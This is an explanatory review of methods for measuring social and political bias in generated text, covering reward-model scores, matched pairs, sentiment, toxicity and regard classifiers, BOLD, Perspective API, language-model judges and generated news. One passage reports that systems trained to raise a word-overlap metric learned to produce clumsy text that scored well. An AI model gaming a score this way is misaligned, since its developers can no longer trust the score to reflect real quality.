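# Measuring bias in generated text, and telling bias apart from quality in preference scores

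## Bias scores, quality scores and preference scores

Language models write news summaries, company profiles and answers to political questions, and researchers check such text for bias by scoring it. The scorer may be a list of loaded words, a classifier, another language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which learns from people's choices between texts and gives any response a single number. Researchers average the scores of texts about each of two groups and subtract one average from the other to get a score gap. Computing the gap takes a few lines of code, so most of the difficulty is in interpreting it.

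Suppose a short news item reads, "The board of a shipping company has appointed its finance director as chief executive. She joined the firm in 2009 and takes over in March." A second version differs only in having "He" instead of "She". A scorer gives the first version 1.8 and the second 2.1. What does the difference of 0.3 show?

If two texts differ only in whether the pronoun is "he" or "she" but get different scores, the scorer is responding to the pronoun, not to the quality of the writing. If this happens across many such pairs, and gender should make no difference to the score, the scorer is biased.

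In a different set-up, a language model writes both items from the same notes, once about a woman and once about a man. The item about the woman mentions her two children, and the item about the man mentions his record on costs. The scores are again 1.8 and 2.1. This time the gap may well show that the generator, the model that wrote the texts, treats women and men differently. But it may still come from the scorer's response to the pronoun. It may also reflect quality, because perhaps the item about the woman left out the starting date and is simply a worse piece of news writing.

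The same gap in scores can be used to test for bias in the generator or in the scorer. Testing the generator requires trusting the scorer, while testing the scorer requires assuming that the texts are equally good. The numbers look the same in a results table either way, and a researcher who makes the wrong assumption will attribute the bias to the wrong source.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Skywork, a widely used family of open reward models, by having it score the same response under two prompts (user requests) that differed only in whether they described a man or a woman. The response scored higher under the male prompt in 73.8% of comparisons. When the prompts differed in race, it scored higher under the white prompt in 69.0%. The average increase was about 0.24 points in both cases.

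That lift has two parts. One is a constant preference for male and white prompts, which is hard to interpret because nothing in a reward model's training guarantees a common scale across prompts. The other is a bonus for a response scored under the prompt it was written for, about 0.15 points for gender and 0.09 for race. The bonus is more informative because a difference in scale can't explain it. It shows that the reward model gives higher scores to content tailored to the group in the prompt.

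A scorer like this would distort the results of a study of generators. Demir and colleagues criticise older tests for a related reason. Those tests score each generated text alone, for instance for its sentiment or its regard (how favourably it presents a social group), and such scores mix bias in the text with the effect of the name itself. Demir and colleagues instead rewrite the answer about the man so that it concerns a woman, then compare it with the answer about the woman.

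### What counts as bias

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), uses "social bias" to mean that social groups are treated differently, or fare differently, because of long-standing power imbalances between them. Three of the harms it lists matter most for scored text.

Unequal portrayal means that a text presents one group less fully or less favourably than another, as when a chatbot replies "I'm sorry to hear that" to a man who says he is an autistic father. Stereotyping attaches a fixed, usually negative trait to a group, as when a model links Muslims with terrorism. Unequal quality of service concerns the people who use a system more than the people it describes. For example, software more often misclassifies posts as non-English when they are written in African American Language (AAL), the variety of English spoken by many Black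 people in the United States and Canada, than when equivalent posts are written in standard American English.

Political slant is the political lean of a text, as rated by readers or scored by a trained classifier. It fits their definition less well, since supporters of a tax cut are not a social group in the relevant sense. It still belongs here because researchers measure it with the same tools and have the same problem interpreting the results.

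Some differences between a model's responses for different groups are appropriate. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and had a language model label each pair under a fixed policy. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the group should make no difference. In 379, it changes what a correct answer contains: a list of notable female film-makers should differ from a list of notable male ones, and some health risks differ by sex. In the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either the same or different answers would be reasonable. Equal treatment was therefore not clearly the right standard for about a third of the pairs.

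The same holds for the news item. Gender is irrelevant to a routine appointment, but if the new chief executive is the first woman to run a ninety-year-old company, a good reporter would mention it. Someone has to decide which case applies before scoring starts, and Gallegos and colleagues state plainly that this is a value judgement on which people with different stakes will disagree.

### Matched pairs and group averages

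The two versions of the news item form a matched pair, two texts meant to differ in only one attribute. Length, topic, grammar and facts stay fixed, so they cannot explain the gap.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran this comparison on sentences much like the running example. They used 240 pairs built from templates about people in various occupations, with a female pronoun in one version and a male pronoun in the other, and closely examined five strong reward models. One model ranked the male version higher in about 73% of pairs. Two ranked the female version higher, in about 65% and 60% of pairs. The other two showed no clear tendency either way.

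The five scorers leaned in opposite directions on the same sentences, so the quality of the sentences is unlikely to explain their leanings. If the sentences about men were better, we would expect five capable scorers to lean the same way.

The method assumes that the swap changes only the intended attribute, which is hard to guarantee in English. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez replaced "he" or "she" with a neutral "they", the verb also changed from "was" to "were" in 34 of 240 pairs. In the comparison with female versions, the reward models scored those pairs differently from the rest. Even a swap from female to male needs rules, because "her" becomes "him" in "the board chose her" but "his" in "her predecessor". An automatic rule for swapping race has to leave "Black Friday" and "White House" unchanged.

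The alternative to pairing is to compare the average scores of texts associated with each group. Demographic parity is the requirement that these averages match.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, argue for this approach over matched pairs. They point out that people from different groups ask different questions and rarely mention their group. A test that swaps "he" for "she" in one fixed question misses these differences. A model could also pass the test by ignoring the swapped word and still answer one group's actual questions badly. The objection is fair, because matched pairs give a clear answer but only to a narrow question.

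Comparing group averages is realistic, but it relies on the strong assumption that the texts from each group are equally good to begin with. Song and colleagues include this assumption in their definition. They tried to meet it by using abstracts of research papers from eight disciplines, 2,000 from each, reasoning that experts wrote them all. They gave each reward model a request to write an abstract for a given title, with the real abstract as the response. For all eight models, average scores differed significantly across disciplines, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed significantly under every model.

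That alone doesn't show bias against, say, economists. The abstracts are probably competent because experts wrote them, but a mathematics abstract and a biology abstract can still differ in length, notation or readability, and any of these could change the score. A feature that differs between the groups' texts and also affects the score is a confounder, and averaging the scores within each group doesn't remove its effect.

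Song and colleagues also found that five of the other seven models ranked the disciplines much as the largest one did, with correlations above 0.8. They took this as a sign of systemic bias, perhaps from similar training data. The agreement could also arise if the abstracts themselves differed in ways that affect most scorers' ratings. On the matched sentences about occupations, where the texts were nearly identical, the scorers disagreed about the direction of the difference.

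The term "demographic parity" does not always refer to average scores. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies it to how well a reward model predicts people's choices. Under this definition, the model's average probability of ranking the response people preferred above the one they rejected should be the same for every group. A reward model could meet that standard and still give one group's texts consistently lower scores. The paper also defines a version that compares groups only within levels of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in a tutoring system. This removes one confounder at a time, and only if someone has identified and recorded it.

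### How a reward model learns its score

Reward models need a closer look than the other scorers because nobody writes down what their scores measure. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly uses only which response the person preferred.

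The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its representation of the prompt and response into one number, the preference score. During training, it scores both responses in a pair and is adjusted so that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. After training on many such pairs, the reward model can score a response that no person has judged, without a second response for comparison.

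Suppose an annotator sees two drafts about the new chief executive and picks the one that gives her starting date. The reward model receives both texts and the choice but not the reason for it, so it must infer from thousands of other choices whether the date, the length or the tone mattered. Lambert notes that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, so the chosen draft isn't necessarily correct, and both drafts may be poor.

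Developers use the finished score in three main ways. The simplest is evaluation, where they score the outputs of two systems to see which does better on average.

Preference scores are also used in best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 113 reward models in *RewardBench 2*. They generated 16 candidate answers per prompt, kept the one each reward model scored highest, and measured how good the kept answers were on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. Reward models that did well on the paper's benchmark, where the task is to pick the one correct response out of four, also tended to select better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

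The third use is training. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Benchmark scores were a weaker guide to how well a reward model worked for this purpose. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models, while some top scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

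The biases that matter depend on how a developer plans to use the scores. If all sixteen drafts are about the same woman, a fixed penalty for "she" lowers every score equally, so the same draft still wins. If the prompt leaves the executive's gender open and some drafts say "he", the penalty can change which draft wins.

### Why developers treat the score as a measure of quality

Much of what language models write has no right answer to check against. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can prefer one but neither is correct. News paragraphs are partly like this, because their clarity and emphasis are matters of judgement, although facts such as dates can be checked.

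Older automatic metrics counted the words that a generated text shared with a reference text, so a good paragraph in different words scored badly. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that when developers trained systems to raise the overlap, the systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Human judges avoid the problem but are expensive. Lambert puts even a smaller contract for preference data at around half a million dollars. Many teams avoid this expense by using a ready-made reward model, which needs no reference text and can score a million paragraphs.

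Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do essentially the same job, which is to score how good a text is. Researchers already treat them as interchangeable. For example, *AutoMetrics* (2025), a toolkit for approximating human judgements of text, includes several high-ranking reward models among its metrics.

A general reward model may not measure writing quality well. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested how well scorers judged whether a piece of writing met detailed requirements. A reward model built for that task reached a correlation of 94.6 (out of 100), close to the 95.7 of human annotators. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had topped the leaderboard published by Malik and colleagues, reached only 75.4, while an ordinary language model of similar size reached 85.4 when asked to act as a judge. Gehrmann found something similar in translation, where a small three-year-old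 metric picked the better English-to-Chinese version 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o.

A preference score covers more than quality. Gehrmann points out that a reward model also has to reward a system for refusing improper requests and avoiding toxic language, as its developer's policies require. The reward model can also learn annotators' prejudices. Choi and colleagues argue that demographic skews in people's choices pass through the reward model into the language models trained with it. If annotators slightly preferred news items about male executives, the reward model could learn that preference along with their preference for clear sentences, and both would affect the same score.

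## Measuring bias with word counts and classifiers

Before reward models, researchers scored generated text with tools designed to measure a specific property. They counted the words that appeared near "she" and "he", or used a classifier to estimate how negative or insulting a sentence was. Knowing what a tool is meant to measure sometimes makes a score gap between groups easier to interpret, but the choice of tool and settings can determine which group scores worse.

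Most of these studies follow the same procedure. The researcher writes prompts that name a group, such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". The researcher then has a language model continue each prompt many times, because the model picks its words partly at random and a single continuation is weak evidence. A scorer gives each continuation a number, and the researcher compares the numbers for the two groups.

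Although the prompts form a matched pair, one continuation may be about a nurse in Ohio and the other about a man who sells cars. The researcher wants to measure these differences because they show how the word "woman" affects the generator's output.

### Three ways to compute the gap

The simplest scorer is a count. In *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, Bordia and Bowman (2019) gave each word *w* a co-occurrence score, based on how often it appears near female words such as "she" and near male words such as "he":

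$$\text{bias}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{female})}{P(w \mid \text{male})}$$

A word that appears equally often near female and male words scores zero. If "children" makes up three of every thousand words near female words and one of every thousand near male words, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. "Near" can mean within ten words on either side. Bordia and Bowman also tried a version that counts the whole text but gives distant words less weight.

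They applied the score to news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. With the ten-word window, the average absolute score was 0.72 in the articles and 0.51 in text from a small language model trained on them. Some of this apparent reduction in bias may just reflect the model's poor writing. Its output was barely coherent (one sample begins "camilla said she talked to anyone"), and when words follow one another almost at random, associations of every kind get weaker.

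Word counts also don't measure what a sentence means. Gallegos and colleagues point out that a slur appears near the group's name in a text condemning the slur, just as it does in an abusive text.

A classifier gives every text its own score, and the researcher then has to summarise the scores for each group. One summary is the ratio of group means:

$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{\text{mean score of texts about group 1}}{\text{mean score of texts about group 2}}$$

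If texts about women have an average toxicity score of 0.03 and texts about men average 0.02, the ratio is 1.5, but the averages differ by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the denominator is close to zero, a few texts can change the ratio a lot.

Means also hide differences in spread. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed an alternative in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They change the group named in a prompt, generate many continuations for each version, and measure the distance between the two whole distributions of sentiment scores. This is counterfactual sentiment bias, and the distance is called Wasserstein-1:

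$$W_1 = \text{average over } \tau \text{ of } \left| P(S_A > \tau) - P(S_B > \tau) \right|$$

*S* is a text's sentiment score, from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold above which a text counts as positive. The demographic parity gap at a given threshold is the difference between the groups' shares of positive texts. The formula averages this gap over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so nobody has to choose one.

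Suppose four continuations about a woman score 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and four about a man score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Both groups average 0.5, so the ratio of means is 1. But with a threshold of 0.7, a quarter of the texts about the woman count as positive and none of the texts about the man do. When the groups have the same number of texts, you can average this gap over all thresholds by sorting both lists, pairing the scores in order, and averaging the absolute differences. Here the differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a distance of 0.2. The model's tone is even when it writes about the man but ranges from harsh to glowing when it writes about the woman, and the means don't show this difference.

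Huang and colleagues had GPT-2, a 2019 language model, write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 about a friend who is an accountant. The texts about the baker were more positive, and the distance between the two sets of sentiment scores was 0.13.

The measure doesn't show which group did better. It also can't be negative, so two random samples from the same distribution will almost always be some distance apart. Splitting the baker texts in half and measuring the distance between the halves shows how much of the 0.13 could be noise.

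### Sentiment, toxicity and regard

The classifier could score sentiment, toxicity or regard, and these can differ for the same sentence. Take "The finance director, a kind and respected colleague, died on Friday after a violent attack at her home." A sentiment tool will probably rate it negative because of "died", "violent" and "attack". A toxicity classifier should give it a low score because nothing in it is rude or abusive. The sentence's regard for the director is positive because it leaves a reader thinking well of her.

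If a model wrote many such sentences about women and few about men, the average sentiment scores for the two groups would differ. The gap might matter, since always casting women as victims is a form of unequal portrayal. But it would be a different fault from contempt, and sentiment scores don't distinguish between them.

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced regard in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* for this reason. They had people label generated sentences for both sentiment and regard, with "XYZ" in place of the group's name. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" neutral, although its regard is negative.

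The difference between sentiment and regard matters more for some subjects than for others. In sentences about how people saw someone, the human labels for the two had a correlation of 0.95. In sentences about jobs, the correlation fell to 0.70, because people describe jobs in neutral words but think more highly of some than of others. VADER, a widely used sentiment tool that adds up ratings from a word list and adjusts them for context, correlated less closely with the human regard labels, at 0.69 for the first kind of sentence and 0.54 for jobs. Sentiment is therefore a poor substitute for regard in news about appointments and careers.

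Sheng and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict regard. Of their 302 labelled sentences, they used 212 for training and 30 for the final test, where the best model was right about 79% of the time. The test was so small that each sentence changed the accuracy by more than three percentage points. Researchers still use this classifier on text from much newer models.

*Directed Social Regard* (2026) measures regard along several dimensions, such as opposition, aid and victimization, and scores a text's attitude toward each person, group or topic separately. For the sentence about the finance director, such a scheme could record both respect for her and the harm she suffered.

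### BOLD

Hand-written prompts such as "The woman worked as" are short and rather artificial, and they may provoke bias that ordinary prompts would not. To avoid this, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) built *BOLD* from 23,679 prompts taken from the openings of English Wikipedia sentences, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". The prompts cover 43 groups in five domains: profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology.

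Two design choices address problems from the previous section. The gender prompts are all about actors, so differences between men's and women's professions can't confound the comparison, but the gender results cover only actors. Dhamala and colleagues also replaced people's names with "Person", and the names of religions, ideologies and professions with "XYZ", before scoring, so that the scorer can't react to the names themselves, although other clues to the group can remain.

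The metrics didn't all show bias in the same direction. Across the Wikipedia originals and the text from several models, VADER rated 6.9% of texts about men and 4.7% of texts about women as negative. But for GPT-2's texts alone, the regard classifier rated 33.0% of those about women and 27.9% of those about men as negative.

Dhamala and colleagues checked three of their metrics against crowd workers' labels, with at least three people labelling each text. Gender polarity, which measures whether a text reads as being about a man or a woman, agreed best with the labels, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. Even the version that only counted words like "he" and "she" reached 0.88. The correlations were 0.52 for sentiment and 0.58 for toxicity.

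They concluded that the metrics approximate human judgement well. That seems generous for sentiment and toxicity. VADER matched the human label on about 81% of texts, but mostly because so many texts were neutral. It identified only 53% of the texts that people called negative. The toxicity classifier identified 67% of the toxic texts, in a check of just 152 texts. The crowd workers didn't check the regard metric.

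Toxicity was also hard to compare because it was rare. The classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of texts overall, so a comparison between two religions could depend on one or two sentences.

### How tools and settings changed the answer

*Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit et al., 2022) tested how fragile such results are by running the standard procedure on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and varying one choice at a time. The procedure is still current, although both models are long out of date.

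The first change was to the sentiment tool. On GPT-2's continuations of BOLD prompts, VADER gave a female-to-male ratio of 1.03, slightly favouring women, and a classifier based on the language model DistilBERT gave 0.94, slightly favouring men. Both ratios are close to 1. The second tool is also somewhat doubtful, because the paper describes it as trained on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions with no sentiment labels.

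The toxicity results are harder to explain away. On GPT-3's continuations of BOLD prompts, the open-source classifier Detoxify gave a ratio of 1.83, meaning it rated the first group's texts nearly twice as toxic as the second group's. Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave 0.85 for the same prompts and settings, meaning it rated the first group's texts less toxic. Detoxify's training data came from competitions that Jigsaw ran, so even tools with a shared origin can differ on which group's texts are more toxic.

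The pattern of disagreement changed when the prompts changed. The second set of prompts below, by Nozza and colleagues, consists of simple templates such as "The woman is the most". The figures are ratios of group means for ten-token continuations, where a token is a word or part of a word.

| GPT-3 prompts | Regard | Toxicity (Detoxify) | Toxicity (Perspective) | Sentiment (VADER) | Sentiment (DistilBERT) |
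|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.03 | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Nozza templates | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.39 |

On the templates, the two toxicity tools roughly agree, but the sentiment tools disagree. Only Detoxify's ratio stays on the same side of 1 for both sets of prompts, and even that ratio drops from 1.83 to 1.22, so a researcher can't fix the problem by subtracting a known error.

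The measured bias also changed with the length of the continuation. For GPT-2 on BOLD, the female-to-male toxicity ratio was 1.07 after ten tokens and 1.43 after fifty. On the templates, the ratio rose and then fell to slightly below where it started. The most extreme case was religion, where texts about Sikhism scored 18 times as toxic as texts about Hinduism after ten tokens and 3.8 times after forty. BOLD has only 12 prompts about Hinduism, so 20 continuations of each gave only 240 short texts. Their average toxicity was probably close to zero, and dividing by it would produce large and unstable ratios.

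Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. In ten-token continuations, GPT-2's texts about men were more toxic than its texts about women at a temperature of 0.6, but less toxic at 1.0. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that raising the temperature increased the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap shrank from 11 points to about 5 only because the texts about women got worse faster, so reporting the gap alone would make this look like an improvement.

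Akyürek and colleagues also varied which continuations they counted. Some studies keep only the most toxic one for each prompt, on the grounds that one vile output can do harm even if the rest are mild. When Akyürek and colleagues counted only the most toxic of 20 continuations, GPT-2's texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans were 1.32 times as toxic as those about European Americans. The ratio fell to 1.05 when they counted the ten most toxic. The two figures are compatible because the first describes the worst cases and the second is closer to typical behaviour, but either could mislead a reader who doesn't know which one the study used.

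In some of the texts, a high toxicity score also did not reflect hostility to the group in the prompt. Detoxify gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to a sentence in which a bride is raped. The sentence is disturbing but not hostile to women, yet the standard procedure would count it as toxicity toward them. Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting results for several prompt sets, tools and settings side by side, and having people check a sample.

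### Identity words and dialect

Toxicity classifiers also make errors that differ by group, which is a serious flaw in a tool for measuring bias. Jigsaw found in its own early tests that Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026). When words like "gay" are overrepresented in the abusive comments used for training, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

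Perspective later improved on this. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared several commercial moderation tools and found that Google's and Microsoft's often flagged neutral sentences that mentioned a group, while Perspective did so less often. The tools also tended to flag people arguing against hate speech or reclaiming a slur.

Dialect causes similar errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence, beginning with a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American Language (AAL) as offensive. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

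*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) shows that the problem has lasted. It tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model. On average, the model gave text in AAL toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as those for text in standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high.

Average scores for two dialects could differ partly because people wrote about different things in them. That objection doesn't apply to "I am a gay man", which is harmless on any reading. The dialect error could plausibly come from the training labels. The same review describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

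A model could therefore write equally civil continuations for Black and white speakers and still show a toxicity gap, only because some of the continuations were in AAL. BOLD's masking of names would not help, since the dialect is in every part of the sentence.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, some developers used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from their training data, and researchers then used Perspective to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flagged harmless text in AAL, researchers could not tell from the grades that it had been removed.

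### What researchers use now

The older tools are still in use. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) released *LangFair*, a software package for testing current language models. It includes co-occurrence scores, Detoxify and Huang and colleagues' sentiment comparison, which uses VADER by default. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) used BOLD with VADER, Detoxify and the 2019 regard classifier to test a model trained so that no single document could influence it much. The model showed less bias in the probabilities it assigned to stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences, but its generated text was not reliably less biased.

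Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

Many of those results were already hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a major benchmark. Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, which might cover the first paragraph or two of a news article.

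The obvious replacements also have problems. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Newer safety classifiers such as Llama Guard let the user write the definition into a prompt, so the score depends on its wording. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions.

Researchers now use language models as judges for some of this work, describing the bias in a prompt and asking a strong model to label each text. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) measures regard this way, asking the model whether a text presents a group positively, negatively or neutrally and giving it examples of each. A judge can account for context that a word list misses, and it doesn't need a few hundred labelled sentences first.

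Judges agree with people fairly well on some questions and poorly on others. In *AccessEval* (2025), which tests for disability bias, three judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.86. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) had two judges look for gender bias in stories. They matched the majority of four annotators 82% and 86% of the time on which character had higher status, but only about 70% of the time on who the main character was. Agreement was weaker still in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), where the correlation was 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was.

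People also disagree with one another on these questions, which limits how closely any judge can match human labels. In *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), annotators labelled documents as biased toward men, biased toward women or neutral. Their agreement was 0.575, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after the researchers dropped everyone who did badly on test questions.

In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of annotators at a rate of 0.79, compared with 0.74 among the annotators themselves. This doesn't quite make the judge better than a person, because a majority vote cancels out individual mistakes and is easier to match than another individual's label. When annotators reviewed the disputed cases with the judge's label and reasoning in view, they accepted enough of its labels to raise agreement to 0.97. Many of those cases were probably borderline, but a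 confident explanation can also persuade people, and the paper sensibly doesn't count the 0.97 as independent agreement.

A judge could agree with people 86% of the time and still make most of its mistakes by being too harsh on texts about women, which is the error that matters most here. Testing for this bias requires matched pairs of texts.

A judge's scores may also show a larger gap between two groups than people's ratings would. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people's bias ratings rose and fell with the judge's but stayed in a narrower range. They were higher than the judge's when the judge's ratings were low, and slightly lower when the judge's were high.

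Switching from an older tool to a judge can also change which texts count as biased. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) used a rule-based detector and a judge on machine translations. The judge confirmed 49% of the cases the detector had flagged, and only 14% of those flagged for racial bias.

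## Measuring bias in generated news and political text

Researchers can compare a generated news article with a human one, because a journalist has usually written about the same event already. If the generated article is harsher about a woman than the human one, the event itself doesn't explain the difference. A prompt such as "The woman worked as" has no correct continuation to use as a baseline.

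However, the human article may itself be slanted, so a generated article could match it closely and still be biased. The model also has less information than the journalist did, because it is given only a headline or a summary and has to generate the rest.

### Writing articles from headlines

Fang, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Bias of AI-generated content*, tested seven models this way, from GPT-2 to an early version of ChatGPT. All seven are now out of date. They collected 8,629 articles that the *New York Times* and Reuters published between December 2022 and April 2023, recent enough that the models should not have seen them in training. They gave each model the headlines and asked it to write the articles.

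Some earlier studies assumed that unbiased text mentions men and women equally often. Fang and colleagues point out that a report on Argentina's men's football team winning the World Cup will naturally contain more male words. They therefore compared each generated article with its original. For gender, the word-level distance is

$$W = \left| f_{\text{generated}} - f_{\text{original}} \right|$$

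where *f* is the female share of all the gendered words in an article. If the original has six female words and four male ones, and the generated version has three and seven, the distance is 0.3. The average was 0.15 for ChatGPT and 0.32 for GPT-2, with the other models in between.

At the sentence level, they assigned each sentence to the group whose related words appeared in it most often, then scored its sentiment and toxicity. At the document level, they used a statistical model to sort sentences into 250 topics and identified the topics that appeared unusually often in sentences about one group. They then compared how much of each article went to those topics.

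The table gives the percentage of generated articles in which a group had a smaller share of words or topics, or more negative sentiment, than in the original.

| Model | Women: words | Women: sentiment | Women: topics | Black people: words | Black people: sentiment | Black people: topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 73.9 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 81.3 | 46.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-2 | 69.2 | 51.3 | 41.3 | 71.9 | 46.9 | 32.7 |
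| LLaMA-7B | 62.3 | 48.9 | 35.9 | 65.2 | 45.6 | 41.9 |
| ChatGPT | 56.6 | 39.5 | 25.9 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 24.2 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that every model discriminated notably against women and Black people, but the table supports this less well than it first appears to. For six of the seven models, fewer than half of the generated articles had more negative sentiment toward women than the originals. The paper also reports the average fall in sentiment in those articles (0.13 for ChatGPT, on a scale from -1 to 1), but an average over only the articles where sentiment fell will always show a fall.

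The word figures have a different problem, because they cover only originals with at least one female word. This leaves out those where the female share was zero and could not have fallen. Even an unbiased model, whose articles varied at random around the originals, would then show the female share falling more often than rising.

Article length also affects the comparison. The human articles averaged 675 words, ChatGPT's 292 and LLaMA-7B's 208. An article with three gendered words can only have a female share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the share in a short article tends to be further from the original's by chance alone.

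The average change with its sign kept is better evidence, and Fang and colleagues report it for race. In Grover's articles, the White share of race-related words was 20 points higher than in the originals and the Black share was 12 points lower. In ChatGPT's, the White share was 2.4 points higher and the Black share was 1.9 points lower. These changes are statistically significant, but ChatGPT's average distance from the originals, ignoring direction, was 23 points, so most of the differences evidently cancelled out.

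Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, took real questions about jobs, education, money and health from online forums and made a male and a female version of each. Averaged over a whole category, men and women got about equally informative answers. But on most individual questions one gender got a noticeably better answer, sometimes men and sometimes women. These differences can still matter to someone who asks a single question, even though they cancel out on average. Some of them may be random variation between answers.

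Fang and colleagues describe their results as presentation bias, meaning bias in how models report the same facts. They set aside coverage bias, meaning bias in which events and people get reported, though they acknowledge that the originals mention women less than men. But a headline gives a model few facts to report. If a model is given "Shipping company names new chief executive" and writes "he" when the original is about a woman, it has guessed wrongly. A habit of guessing "he" would be a bias worth knowing about, but it wouldn't be presentation bias, because the model didn't have the same facts as the original.

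They also asked the models to write as a journalist who believes in androcentrism, the view that men are superior. ChatGPT refused 89% of these requests, and no other model refused any. The share of female topics fell in 60% of the articles ChatGPT did write, up from 26% with ordinary prompts. Its refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of bias in the articles it does write.

### Measuring a political shift

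In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) selected 2,100 human-written articles, 300 in each of seven categories such as politics, religion, guns and sport, and used summaries written by journalists and editors as prompts. Nine models each wrote three versions of every article: one with no political instruction, one as left-wing news and one as right-wing news. This produced 56,700 articles.

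A classifier estimated the probability that each article was right-wing or left-wing. The alignment score is the first probability minus the second, and the political shift is the difference between the generated and human articles:

$$\Delta PA = (P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{left}})_{\text{generated}} - (P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{left}})_{\text{human}}$$

Suppose the human article has a 0.2 probability of being right-wing and 0.5 of being left-wing, for a score of -0.3. If the generated article has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, its score is -0.6 and the shift is -0.3, a move to the left.

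The subtraction removes some of the classifier's own bias. If the classifier places every article 0.1 too far left, the error cancels, but not if it makes a different error on generated text, for example by scoring a chatbot's careful, slightly bland style as left-wing. Trhlik and Stenetorp trained two classifiers on human news articles and averaged them because one erred toward the left on test articles and the other toward the right.

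The main difference was between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which have also been trained to follow requests. Base models stayed near the centre and didn't respond consistently to a request for left-wing or right-wing news. Most instruction-tuned models shifted left even without a political instruction, and GPT-4 shifted furthest. Asking for right-wing news usually brought them back only to the centre, although Llama 2-Chat did move to the right. Gemma Instruct stayed mostly neutral whatever the request.

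Instruction tuning is a plausible cause, since the study includes base and tuned versions of the same models. But the base and tuned models also received differently worded prompts, because a base model can only continue a text. The base models' apparent neutrality may partly reflect a failure to follow the prompt.

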